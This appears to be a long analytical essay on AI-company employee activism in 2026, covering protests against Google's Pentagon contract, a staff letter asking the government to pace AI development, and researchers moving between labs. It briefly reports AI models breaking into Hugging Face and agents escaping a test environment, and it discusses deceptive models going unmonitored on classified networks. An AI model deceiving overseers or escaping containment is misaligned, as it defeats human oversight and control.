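Google took two months longer to sign, and Alex Turner spent most of that time trying to prevent the deal. He has published an unusually detailed account of his efforts, but it is one participant's version, and he is harsh about several people whose reasons he could only guess at.

Turner began his campaign in January with a different aim. After immigration officers killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies responsible. Google had already ignored a large petition, and he guessed that it wouldn't care if 100 research engineers resigned. He thought a few people who were hard to replace might be enough, and later that one such person might be.

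#### The bet on Jeff Dean

Dean was Google's 30th employee and had publicly called Pretti's killing "absolutely shameful". Turner asked him to lunch while the campaign was still about the immigration contracts, and Dean accepted. Before they met, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and Turner made the military deal his main target. He now hoped Dean would tell Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that he would leave if Google signed. Turner thought Dean's 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons already committed him to leaving.

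Turner preferred one person to a group because Pichai could break up a group. If several senior researchers threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer the most valuable of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million each. Once a few accepted, the others would doubt that the threat was still effective and would stay too. A threat from one person avoids this problem, but it depends entirely on that person's willingness to act.

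#### The petition

Turner still wanted Dean to know that colleagues supported him. On February 26 he posted in a DeepMind discussion channel that the industry should stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people responded with a heart. As he understood it, Google discouraged organising in large channels, so he contacted those people privately. By his count, about 250 employees signed a petition to Dean within a day or two, though The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported more than 100. The signatories asked for Anthropic's two limits: no surveillance of Americans and no autonomous weapons without human oversight. Turner later regretted asking for protection only for Americans, because he had given up part of what he wanted before the negotiations began.

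Several senior employees promised to back Dean if he confronted Pichai. Turner also persuaded Dean to sign the March court brief, which broke publicly with Google's silence.

#### The 25-page proposal

Turner worried that if Dean only asked Pichai not to sign a bad deal, Google would sign a bad deal that looked better. So he spent his holiday writing 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules that Dean could ask for. His draft would ban autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allow uses such as missile defence.

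A review body chosen by the chief scientist would advise on contracts. Management could overrule it, but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI employees. To make the plan easier to accept, Turner gave Google's cloud division two of the seven seats and limited any delay to ten days. He also included some less important demands that he expected to bargain away.

Turner and Dean had lunch on March 17. Dean didn't take up the suggestion that he lead the review body, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On April 1, Turner wrote directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Their junior colleagues seemed enthusiastic but said he wouldn't hear back for months. The senior staff never gave him an assessment. Throughout March, managers had assured Turner that Google wouldn't sign such a deal.

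#### The signing

In late April more than 560 employees, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work (ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*). Turner signed too, although he thought a ban on all classified contracts went too far. Google made the deal anyway, and Turner learned about it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

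The contract allowed the Pentagon to use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. It included wording that the Pentagon "should not" use them for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts said this wording was not enforceable against the Pentagon. Google also had to adjust its safety filters if the government asked. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan that Google lacked even the contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI seemed to have. He added that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other parts might weaken that guarantee.

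Turner left on June 9 without another job lined up. At the time he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system.

Press reports confirm important parts of this story, including the petition, the brief and the contract's weak wording, but they can't show whether Dean could have stopped the deal, as Turner believes he could.

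### The departures that followed

On August 5 Google announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years. He was starting a company called Discovery Loop with three other Google veterans, and Google's parent, Alphabet, would invest in it and supply computing power (Herzlich 2026, *Google's Jeff Dean*). Pichai said they were parting on good terms. Turner added a note to his essay praising Dean for honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon. I wouldn't count his departure as a protest, because people who resign over a company's conduct don't usually accept its investment in their next company, and Google was losing other senior AI staff at the time.

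Two DeepMind employees left in October and gave the military work as a reason. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. She also objected to Google's work for Israel's military. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, said that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI and to have no power to control or veto those uses.

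Both spoke to the BBC, and *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) recounts the interviews in Chinese. Liguori said that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for life, and that people there were afraid to speak. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

Other opponents stayed and tried to form a union. In May, 98 percent of voting Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind backed the attempt, according to Fortune. Bot Mutiny reports that by November a union official was complaining to WIRED that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith.

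### Why Google gave way in 2018 and signed in 2026

The protest was smaller the second time, as far as the signatures show.

| Date | Protest | People who signed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Petition against Project Maven | Thousands | Nolan |
| February 26, 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided" | More than 160 from Google, more than 40 from OpenAI | Axios |
| February 28 | The same letter | 573 from Google, 93 from OpenAI | Mr Branding |
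| March 10 | The same letter | Nearly 900 from both | Nolan |
| Late February | Petition to Jeff Dean | About 250, or more than 100 | Turner; The Decoder |
| March 9 | Court brief for Anthropic | More than 30 from both | Nolan |
| Late April | Letter to Sundar Pichai | More than 560 | ICT Business |
| May 4 | The same letter | About 1,000, according to one DeepMind researcher | Nolan |

Alphabet has nearly 200,000 employees, so even 1,000 signatures represent only about half a percent of its staff. That comparison is a little unfair to the campaigners, since most employees don't build AI models. But thousands of signatures weren't enough in 2018 either until employees began to resign, and few resigned in 2026.

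#### Rival suppliers

OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms before Google signed. On May 1 the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's managers could tell staff that if the company refused, it would lose a customer and the military would still have much the same technology.

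The argument that refusing is pointless because rivals will do the work could also have been made in 2018, since Amazon and Microsoft did take over Google's Maven work. But they did so after Google had withdrawn, and the Pentagon had to put some effort into finding a replacement. In 2026, the replacements were available before Google decided. A refusal by Google would still have mattered, because a second major company refusing alongside Anthropic would have made it harder for the Pentagon to treat refusal as one company's eccentricity.

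#### Retaliation

In 2018 defence officials criticised Google for abandoning the military while continuing to work in China. The Pentagon went further in 2026, when it ordered the removal of Anthropic's products. Google signed about seven weeks later, while both of Anthropic's lawsuits were still awaiting final rulings, so Google's executives had to take the threat of similar treatment seriously. Turner had warned them in a memo that Google was also vulnerable because of its many government contracts and its antitrust cases.

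Fear of the government explains Google's decision to sign an agreement better than it explains why Google got so little in return. OpenAI asked for and got stronger language on surveillance in the same week that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic. Google accepted weaker language eight weeks later. Perhaps the Pentagon was less willing to bargain once it had other suppliers, but given what happened to Turner's proposal, I suspect Google's executives also didn't try very hard.

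#### The missing pledge

Employees won the Maven protest in 2018 without a written promise from Google, which had no AI principles when the protest began. Google's removal of the weapons ban from its principles in 2025 still made a difference. If the 2018 text had remained, executives would have had to explain how a contract with no veto was compatible with it, or change it during a public fight. Instead, they removed the ban a year before the Pentagon's demand, when there was no particular contract to protest against. By 2026, staff were trying to win the same promise again.

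Dean, Hassabis and others had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, and their individual promises still stood. Turner thinks Google's contract meant they had to explain themselves or leave, but there was no procedure for making them do either.

#### Communication and layoffs

Google's closure of internal forums after Maven and its silence about the new deal also hampered the protest. One DeepMind researcher said some colleagues hadn't heard of the letter opposing the deal. Turner still gathered 250 names in a couple of days, so the restrictions made organising slower and less visible but didn't prevent it.

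Layoffs probably made staff more cautious too. The same DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that shrinking headcounts across the industry had made it harder to mount the kind of protest that ended Maven. DeepMind's staff still supplied much of the opposition, but few were willing to resign.

#### A project and a general-purpose model

I think the second campaign was also harder because the product had changed. Maven was a separate project, so an engineer could refuse to work on it and management could end it without affecting anything else. Gemini is one model used by students, businesses and the Pentagon, so a researcher who makes it better at reading images improves it for all of them and can't refuse only the military part.

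Protesters also need a specific use of the technology to object to. In 2018 they could describe drone footage and targeting. Under an any-lawful-use contract on a classified network, even the supplier may never learn how the military uses its model. Amodei has said he doesn't know what part Claude played, if any, in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. A misuse that might provoke a protest as large as the one over Maven could happen without anyone at the company knowing.

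### Partial effects

The campaigners may have delayed Google's deal, though they didn't stop it. The New York Times reported on March 18 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up Maven under pressure from staff. The court brief added to their concern, according to a former official, and some in the administration feared that Google would sign and then back out again. Turner thinks he contributed to this, because he had recruited Dean and nearly half of the Google employees who signed the brief.

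So the 2018 protest still affected Google's relations with the Pentagon a year after the company dropped the principles that came out of it. A customer planning to build a military system around one company's model has to worry about what that company's staff will do in three years. Officials with this worry may hesitate, but they can also demand tighter terms or choose another supplier. In this case they signed, and the delay doesn't seem to have won the employees any better wording.

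Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review. Turner counts this in Google's favour, as evidence that its reviews can sometimes stop a project with an obvious use in weapons. The reviews can't stop uses that the Pentagon never has to describe.

### From weapons to catastrophic risk

People sometimes treat these campaigns as practice for disputes over extinction or loss of control, and the two subjects partly overlap. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's governance was inadequate both for military AI and for developing superintelligence safely. Developers can sometimes catch a deceptive model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Turner expects that, by default, nobody with the right training will read it on a classified network. If he is right, a military contract removes a safeguard against AI escaping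 human control, and employees who get better contract terms also reduce that risk.

Many of the people who oppose military work aren't especially worried about catastrophe. Liguori resigned over what Google was already doing, and Biddle contrasts her with researchers who left because they feared AI might turn against humanity. Kalinowski wanted to keep building robots. Some safety-minded researchers think democracies should have the best military AI, as long as it is properly controlled. A company could therefore satisfy one group while ignoring the other.

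Military contracts are also easier to campaign against than dangerous training runs. A contract has a customer, a text and a signing date, and most people can understand the objection to a machine that kills without human approval. Even Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, said in February that no current language model should be considered for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Opponents of a dangerous training run would have to object to a long series of ordinary decisions about computing power, testing and release dates. Outsiders never see most of these decisions, and experts disagree about how dangerous the result would be.

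Military and safety campaigns differ even more in what the company would have to give up. Google could drop Maven and keep doing everything else, but to stop building more capable models it would have to give up the product on which it is staking much of its future. A safety campaign might have better prospects in one respect, since the government wouldn't necessarily oppose it and could even require every company to slow down together. Without that requirement, a company that slowed down would face the same difficulty as one that refused the Pentagon, because its rivals would carry on.

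## The 2026 staff letter on pacing AI development

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The staff who fought Google's Pentagon deal and the signers of the 2024 right-to-warn letter had instead asked their employers to act.

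Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. If each generation helps build the next, progress could speed up until nobody understands the systems well enough to control them. The signers wrote that the world might need more time, and that it had no tools for slowing every leading company at once.

The signers wanted a pause to be possible later, but they did not ask for an immediate one or for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Some signers went further in their own comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

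### Who signed it and who wrote it

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By August 2 it had 1,324, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

Many of the signers were managers. They included Dario Amodei and four of Anthropic's other co-founders; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist; and Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter the day it appeared.

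*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an early count by Andrew Trask of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google. Based on rough employee numbers from LinkedIn, that was 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. More than 560 Google employees had signed the April letter against classified military work, so the pacing letter got fewer names there even though it criticised nobody at the company. The difference may reflect how signers were recruited more than what employees thought, since thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people.

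Sam Altman told reporters the day after the letter came out that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees don't usually let their employer help write a petition meant to put pressure on it.

The letter's wording was mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, went through it clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi agreed with him about the danger, but thought that the word "stop" would have lost the letter a lot of signatures. The word "pace" allowed both people who thought a slowdown was urgent and people like Dean Ball of OpenAI, who didn't know whether one would ever be necessary,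 to sign.

### Why write to the government?

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The two numbers in each cell show how good the outcome is for A and then for B, on an invented scale.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both companies race, they split the market and face a serious risk of disaster, and each gets a payoff of 1. Both would prefer to slow down together, which gives each of them 3. But if only A slows down, it loses customers and researchers to B, the danger remains, and A gets 0.

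So A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and end up with 1 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline.

Suppose a campaign by A's employees forces A to slow down. A drops from 1 to 0 and B rises from 1 to 4. The employees have hurt their own company, rewarded the less cautious one, and probably not made the world much safer. In his comment on the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI concluded that because nobody is willing to stop unilaterally, "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

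A promise between the companies wouldn't be enough, since each would gain by breaking it. A government could change the payoffs with fines or lost permits. If these took 2 points from a company that raced, A would do better by slowing whatever B did. A would get 3 by slowing and 2 by racing if B slowed, and 0 by slowing and −1 by racing if B raced.

Nobody can punish a company for racing without being able to tell that it is racing, so the signers asked for technical tools as well as rules. thezvi points to MIRI research that found a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if enough information is recorded. An inspector might then be able to rerun a small part of a training job to check whether the company had described it truthfully.

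The table also assumes that each company would most like to race alone. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everybody, including the winner's staff, might rate that outcome at 2 instead of 4. A company run by such people would gladly slow down if it could be sure its rival was doing the same, so reliable inspection might be enough without any penalty.

The Next Web quotes a blunter response to the letter from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." The table is a reasonable answer to that if stopping is the only thing a company can do. But a company can keep competing while it lets outsiders inspect its work or moves staff to safety research. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI start-up Thinking Machines, wrote when he signed that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government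 got involved, though the letter itself did not ask them to.

### Did the staff move their leaders?

If the letter changed executives' minds, we would expect them to have been reluctant before it and more cautious afterwards. If they welcomed it because it required no sacrifice, we would expect them to have already agreed with it, endorsed it quickly and carried on as planned.

The events of that summer mostly fit the second account. On June 4, almost eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Axios reports that Altman said the break-in forced the company to pause some of its training. He did not cite his staff as a reason. Both companies then backed the letter, which did not require them to do anything. That same week, OpenAI also signed a letter from technology companies in favour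 of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such models would be hard to include in an agreed slowdown because nobody can recall them once thousands of people have copies.

xAI provides another test. thezvi noticed that it was the one big company conspicuously missing from the signatures. Yet Elon Musk, who runs it, supported the call for a slowdown in September, and xAI signed the White House accord that month along with its rivals. A leader could evidently move in this direction with hardly any of his staff asking him to in public.

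At Meta, staff and the chief executive disagreed, and Zhao's signature did not commit the company. On the day Zhao signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tight control of AI would mean abandoning American values.

Unlike the 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff, this one contained no threat to resign. One of thezvi's readers argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, and compared this one to physicists' petitions against nuclear weapons, which governments largely disregarded. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed, arguing that officials often can't judge for themselves what matters and that a public statement from credible people makes it easier for them to justify acting.

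The letter was probably useful even if it didn't change any executive's mind, because it showed others that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta thought a slowdown might be necessary. A Google researcher who privately wanted one could now see that, and so could any senator. Schulman called this establishing "common knowledge".

### September: the leaders' calls and a lawsuit

On September 12, Amodei went beyond the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models. He said this would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to be worth studying for signs of deception, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

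The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the general direction.

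In his essay, Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the staff letter and linked to the letter. But he had signed it himself, so this hardly shows that the staff persuaded him. He gave two reasons for changing his mind, the speed at which AI was improving itself and the Hugging Face break-in, and didn't mention pressure from employees. A New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) noted that the essay came days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The resignation may have affected when Amodei published the essay, but four days is little time to develop a plan for three levels of coordination.

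Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI). They accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would leave subscribers with a worse product for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that most of the alleged coordination took place on September 12, but that the plaintiffs trace its beginnings to the July letter and quote the letter's line about "intense competitive pressure" as evidence.

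This looks weak as an attack on the employees. Their letter was a request to the government, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They also don't object to one company slowing down by itself. They object to rivals agreeing privately to slow down together, which is the move from the bottom right of the table to the top left. Even so, staff who are thinking of organising across companies now know that a lawyer may quote them in a complaint.

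The suit also makes writing to Washington look more sensible. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October, lawmakers and White House officials saw the AI executives as a growing political liability.

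Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment again, and Fortune reported on September 26 that the company was pausing training for a second time. Accidents led to both pauses, and no petition had asked for one.

A US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later praised, was the closest thing to the international effort the signers wanted. The two governments can use it to warn each other, but not to learn how fast each other's companies are developing AI. No public evidence connects the hotline to the letter.

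### November: proposals, a delay and a charge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) set out what a law might contain: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators based inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and some means of pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or a release. Amodei still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

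David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competition. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb but small ones can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales, and all the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that people can download and modify.

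Karpf (2026), a critic with very different politics, had raised a related suspicion in September, noting in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for everyone to slow down. The leader gains more from a joint slowdown than the table suggests, because it keeps its lead. Employees who own shares gain as well, so a thousand signatures don't refute the suspicion.

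Better evidence against it came in November, when Anthropic accepted a disadvantage that its rivals didn't have to. Amodei disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival was three months behind, Anthropic gave up almost half its lead. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. It went on selling its existing models as before.

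Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to make every company wait roughly four to six times as long. The difference gives some idea of how much caution a company will accept alone and how much more it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

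The delay and the transfers are the steps since July most plausibly connected with employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published a week before the essay, drew on more than two dozen sources who described arguments inside both companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit first. In reply, Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the pretraining delay, and OpenAI's said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

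The companies changed their plans while their staff were worried, and in the direction the staff wanted, but that doesn't show that the staff caused the change. Amodei said that Anthropic had acted proactively and not because of any incident, and he didn't credit employees. He had also been publicly worried for months, so he may not have needed staff to force him to act. But alignment researchers were probably among the people who told him what the next model still lacked, so they may have helped to set the date without threatening anything.

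By December, the signers' request had produced little outside the companies. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which could improve a bill's chances, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Anthropic's postponed training run is due to begin the same month. Employees who think the security or alignment work is unfinished will then be able to object to a specific decision by a company that has already said it would wait.

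## Whether researchers move to companies they think safer

Employees who lose an argument about a training run can leave for a competitor. If enough researchers prefer careful employers, a careless company will find hiring harder and more expensive, even if none of its employees sign a letter or threaten to quit.

### The market argument

In May 2024, Jan Leike left OpenAI for an almost identical job at Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took the move as a sign that commitment to safety might become an important factor in hiring, alongside pay and access to chips. If researchers will accept less pay from a safer employer, that employer can hire for less, and its rivals have to match its caution.

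In the simplest version, each researcher takes the job for which this total is highest:

pay + value placed on the employer's safety

The value a researcher places on a company's safety is the yearly pay they would give up to work there instead of at a less careful company.

Suppose a careful company offers a researcher $900,000 a year and a faster rival offers $1.2 million. She would give up as much as $400,000 a year to work at the careful company, so she accepts its offer despite the $300,000 gap. A colleague with the same two offers would give up at most $100,000, so he joins the rival.

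If a company employs 500 researchers who each accepted $300,000 a year less than a rival offered because they think the company is safer, it saves $150 million a year, which it could spend on testing.

But the rival could win these people back without becoming more careful, by raising its offers to just over $1.3 million. That would cost about $50 million more a year for all 500. If matching the other company's caution meant releasing a model two months late and losing $1 billion in sales, a year of the raises would cost a twentieth as much.

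OpenAI seems to have responded by offering more money when Ilya Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, tried to hire its researchers. OpenAI's counteroffers reportedly included retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Competition for safety-minded researchers can therefore raise their pay without making their employer safer. It puts more pressure on a company that needs particular people who won't join a reckless employer at any salary.

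### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and his sister Daniela was its vice president of safety and policy, according to Contrary Research. They left with several colleagues and started a competitor, Anthropic. Benjamin Mann, another co-founder, has said they left because safety "wasn't the top priority there", according to Wccftech's *Anthropic co-founder says Meta tried poaching his employees but they remain steadfast*.

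Anthropic's founding is the best example of researchers moving for the sake of safety, because many of the usual rival explanations don't fit. The new company had no successful product to attract them and far less computing power than OpenAI. The founders could hope to get rich because they would own a large share of the company, but in 2021 nobody could count on it being worth more than a trillion dollars five years later. They also gave researchers who left OpenAI later, such as Leike, another place to continue the same research with a frontier company's models.

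The market argument also predicts that OpenAI would become more careful after losing safety-minded researchers. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team computing power, a promise it didn't keep. The promise may have helped it recruit worried researchers, but there is no public evidence that competition from Anthropic caused it.

The main objection is that the founders added a competitor to the race. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic slows one frontier company and speeds up another. If she works on making models more capable, the total effort on that work barely changes, whereas it would fall if she left for a university or a nonprofit. The move can still help if the new employer uses her work more carefully or if its example leads others to be careful, but it does harm if her old employer speeds up in response.

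Anthropic's share offering documents partly support the objection. In October 2026 Mowshowitz took them to mean that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the company would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. The next month it decided to delay a training run by six weeks, which was more than one would expect from his reading, but still a small delay for a company founded because others were moving too fast.

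### Two sets of figures

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that helps start-ups recruit, used public LinkedIn profiles to track careers at the leading AI companies in 2023 and 2024. It reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

The firm's next annual talent report, SignalFire (2026), has no figures on retention at individual AI companies or movement between them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) has the newest numbers, which Zeki Data, a British data company, gave to Nolan. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers and executives and may have missed people with little public information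 about them. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | People hired for each one who left (Zeki) | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 | 27% |
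| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | No figure |

The hiring ratios are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026. SignalFire's figure for Meta covers the whole company, because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page.

Anthropic does best on every measure, but its lead over DeepMind in retention means very little. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, so SignalFire probably didn't track many more than a hundred people there for two full years. Two or three more departures at Anthropic would have erased the lead. DeepMind also reportedly made some researchers wait six to twelve months on full pay before they could join a rival, and they might have kept listing DeepMind as their employer while they waited.

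The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too large for a few people's decisions to explain, so something made OpenAI's staff more likely to leave. But during these years OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and several of its leaders resigned, and employees could have left because of that turmoil rather than any view on safety.

### What size and growth can explain

When people move between a large company and a small one, the small one will usually gain more than it loses, even if nobody prefers either company. In late 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300, according to Pasricha. If 10 percent of each workforce moved to the other company, 77 people would go to Anthropic and 30 to OpenAI, a ratio of 2.6 to 1.

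New employees rarely leave in their first few months, so it may be fairer to count only people who had been at their company for most of the year. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, and Anthropic had 85 in January. If the same share of each group had moved to the other company, about 4.4 people would have gone from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who went the other way.

SignalFire seems to have counted people without adjusting for company size, since it says that part of the movement from DeepMind was to be expected because of DeepMind's larger team. Its phrase "8 times more likely" could mean that it did adjust, though. If it didn't, size accounts for much of the 8 to 1 ratio, but each OpenAI engineer was still roughly two or three times as likely to move to Anthropic as each Anthropic engineer was to move to OpenAI. OpenAI also had more new jobs to fill that year, which should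 have drawn people towards it, so some of the engineers who left for Anthropic really did prefer it.

Growth distorts Zeki's hiring ratios in a similar way. Two companies might each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them. If one grows by 27 percent, it hires 370 people, or 3.7 for each departure. If the other grows by 152 percent, it hires 1,620, or about 16 for each departure. The second company then looks more than four times as attractive, even though employees at both are equally likely to leave.

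The same calculation gives almost 11 hires for each departure at OpenAI's growth rate. OpenAI's actual figure in 2025 was 5.7, while Anthropic's was 22, compared with a calculated 16. The comparison is rough because it combines average growth since 2022 with ratios from a single year. Anthropic's people still seem to have left less often than OpenAI's, though these figures don't explain why.

### Money, chips and colleagues

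If researchers were giving up pay for safety, Anthropic should be able to pay less than its rivals, yet it reportedly pays the most. *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that base salaries in 2025 visa filings reached $530,000 for technical staff at OpenAI and $690,000 for research engineers at Anthropic. Those are the highest salaries listed for foreign hires and exclude shares, so they can't be used to compare typical pay. But The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* repeats the claim that no other AI company pays more.

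Nobody has measured whether researchers accept lower pay to work at Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and the visible salaries give no sign that they do. The market argument could still hold, because Anthropic may have to pay well to attract the few people who are both exceptionally skilled and worried about AI, and it might have to pay even more without its reputation.

Hope that the share price will rise is even harder to separate from concern for safety as a reason for joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in September 2023, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, and $1.5 trillion when it listed. The share price rose less than the company's value because Anthropic kept issuing new shares, but people who joined in 2023 still did extremely well. Their choice to join therefore doesn't show whether they came for the money or the mission.

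The listing may help to distinguish them. New recruits now receive shares at a market price and can no longer hope for a jump when the company goes public, while long-serving staff will increasingly be able to sell and leave. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published the day trading began, raised the possibility of mass departures. If Anthropic is still attracting far more people than it loses at the end of 2027, hopes of a listing can't be the main reason.

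Some employees have already moved the other way. On November 5, 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's listing, TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* reported that Cat Wu, who had run product for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had joined OpenAI. The Claude Code team had lost three senior people in two weeks.

Many researchers want to work where the most interesting research is happening. *All at One Company* describes why Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2026, and quotes his worry that outside a frontier company his judgment would "inevitably start to drift" because he wouldn't understand how the newest systems worked. That is a reason to join whichever company is ahead, whether or not it is careful.

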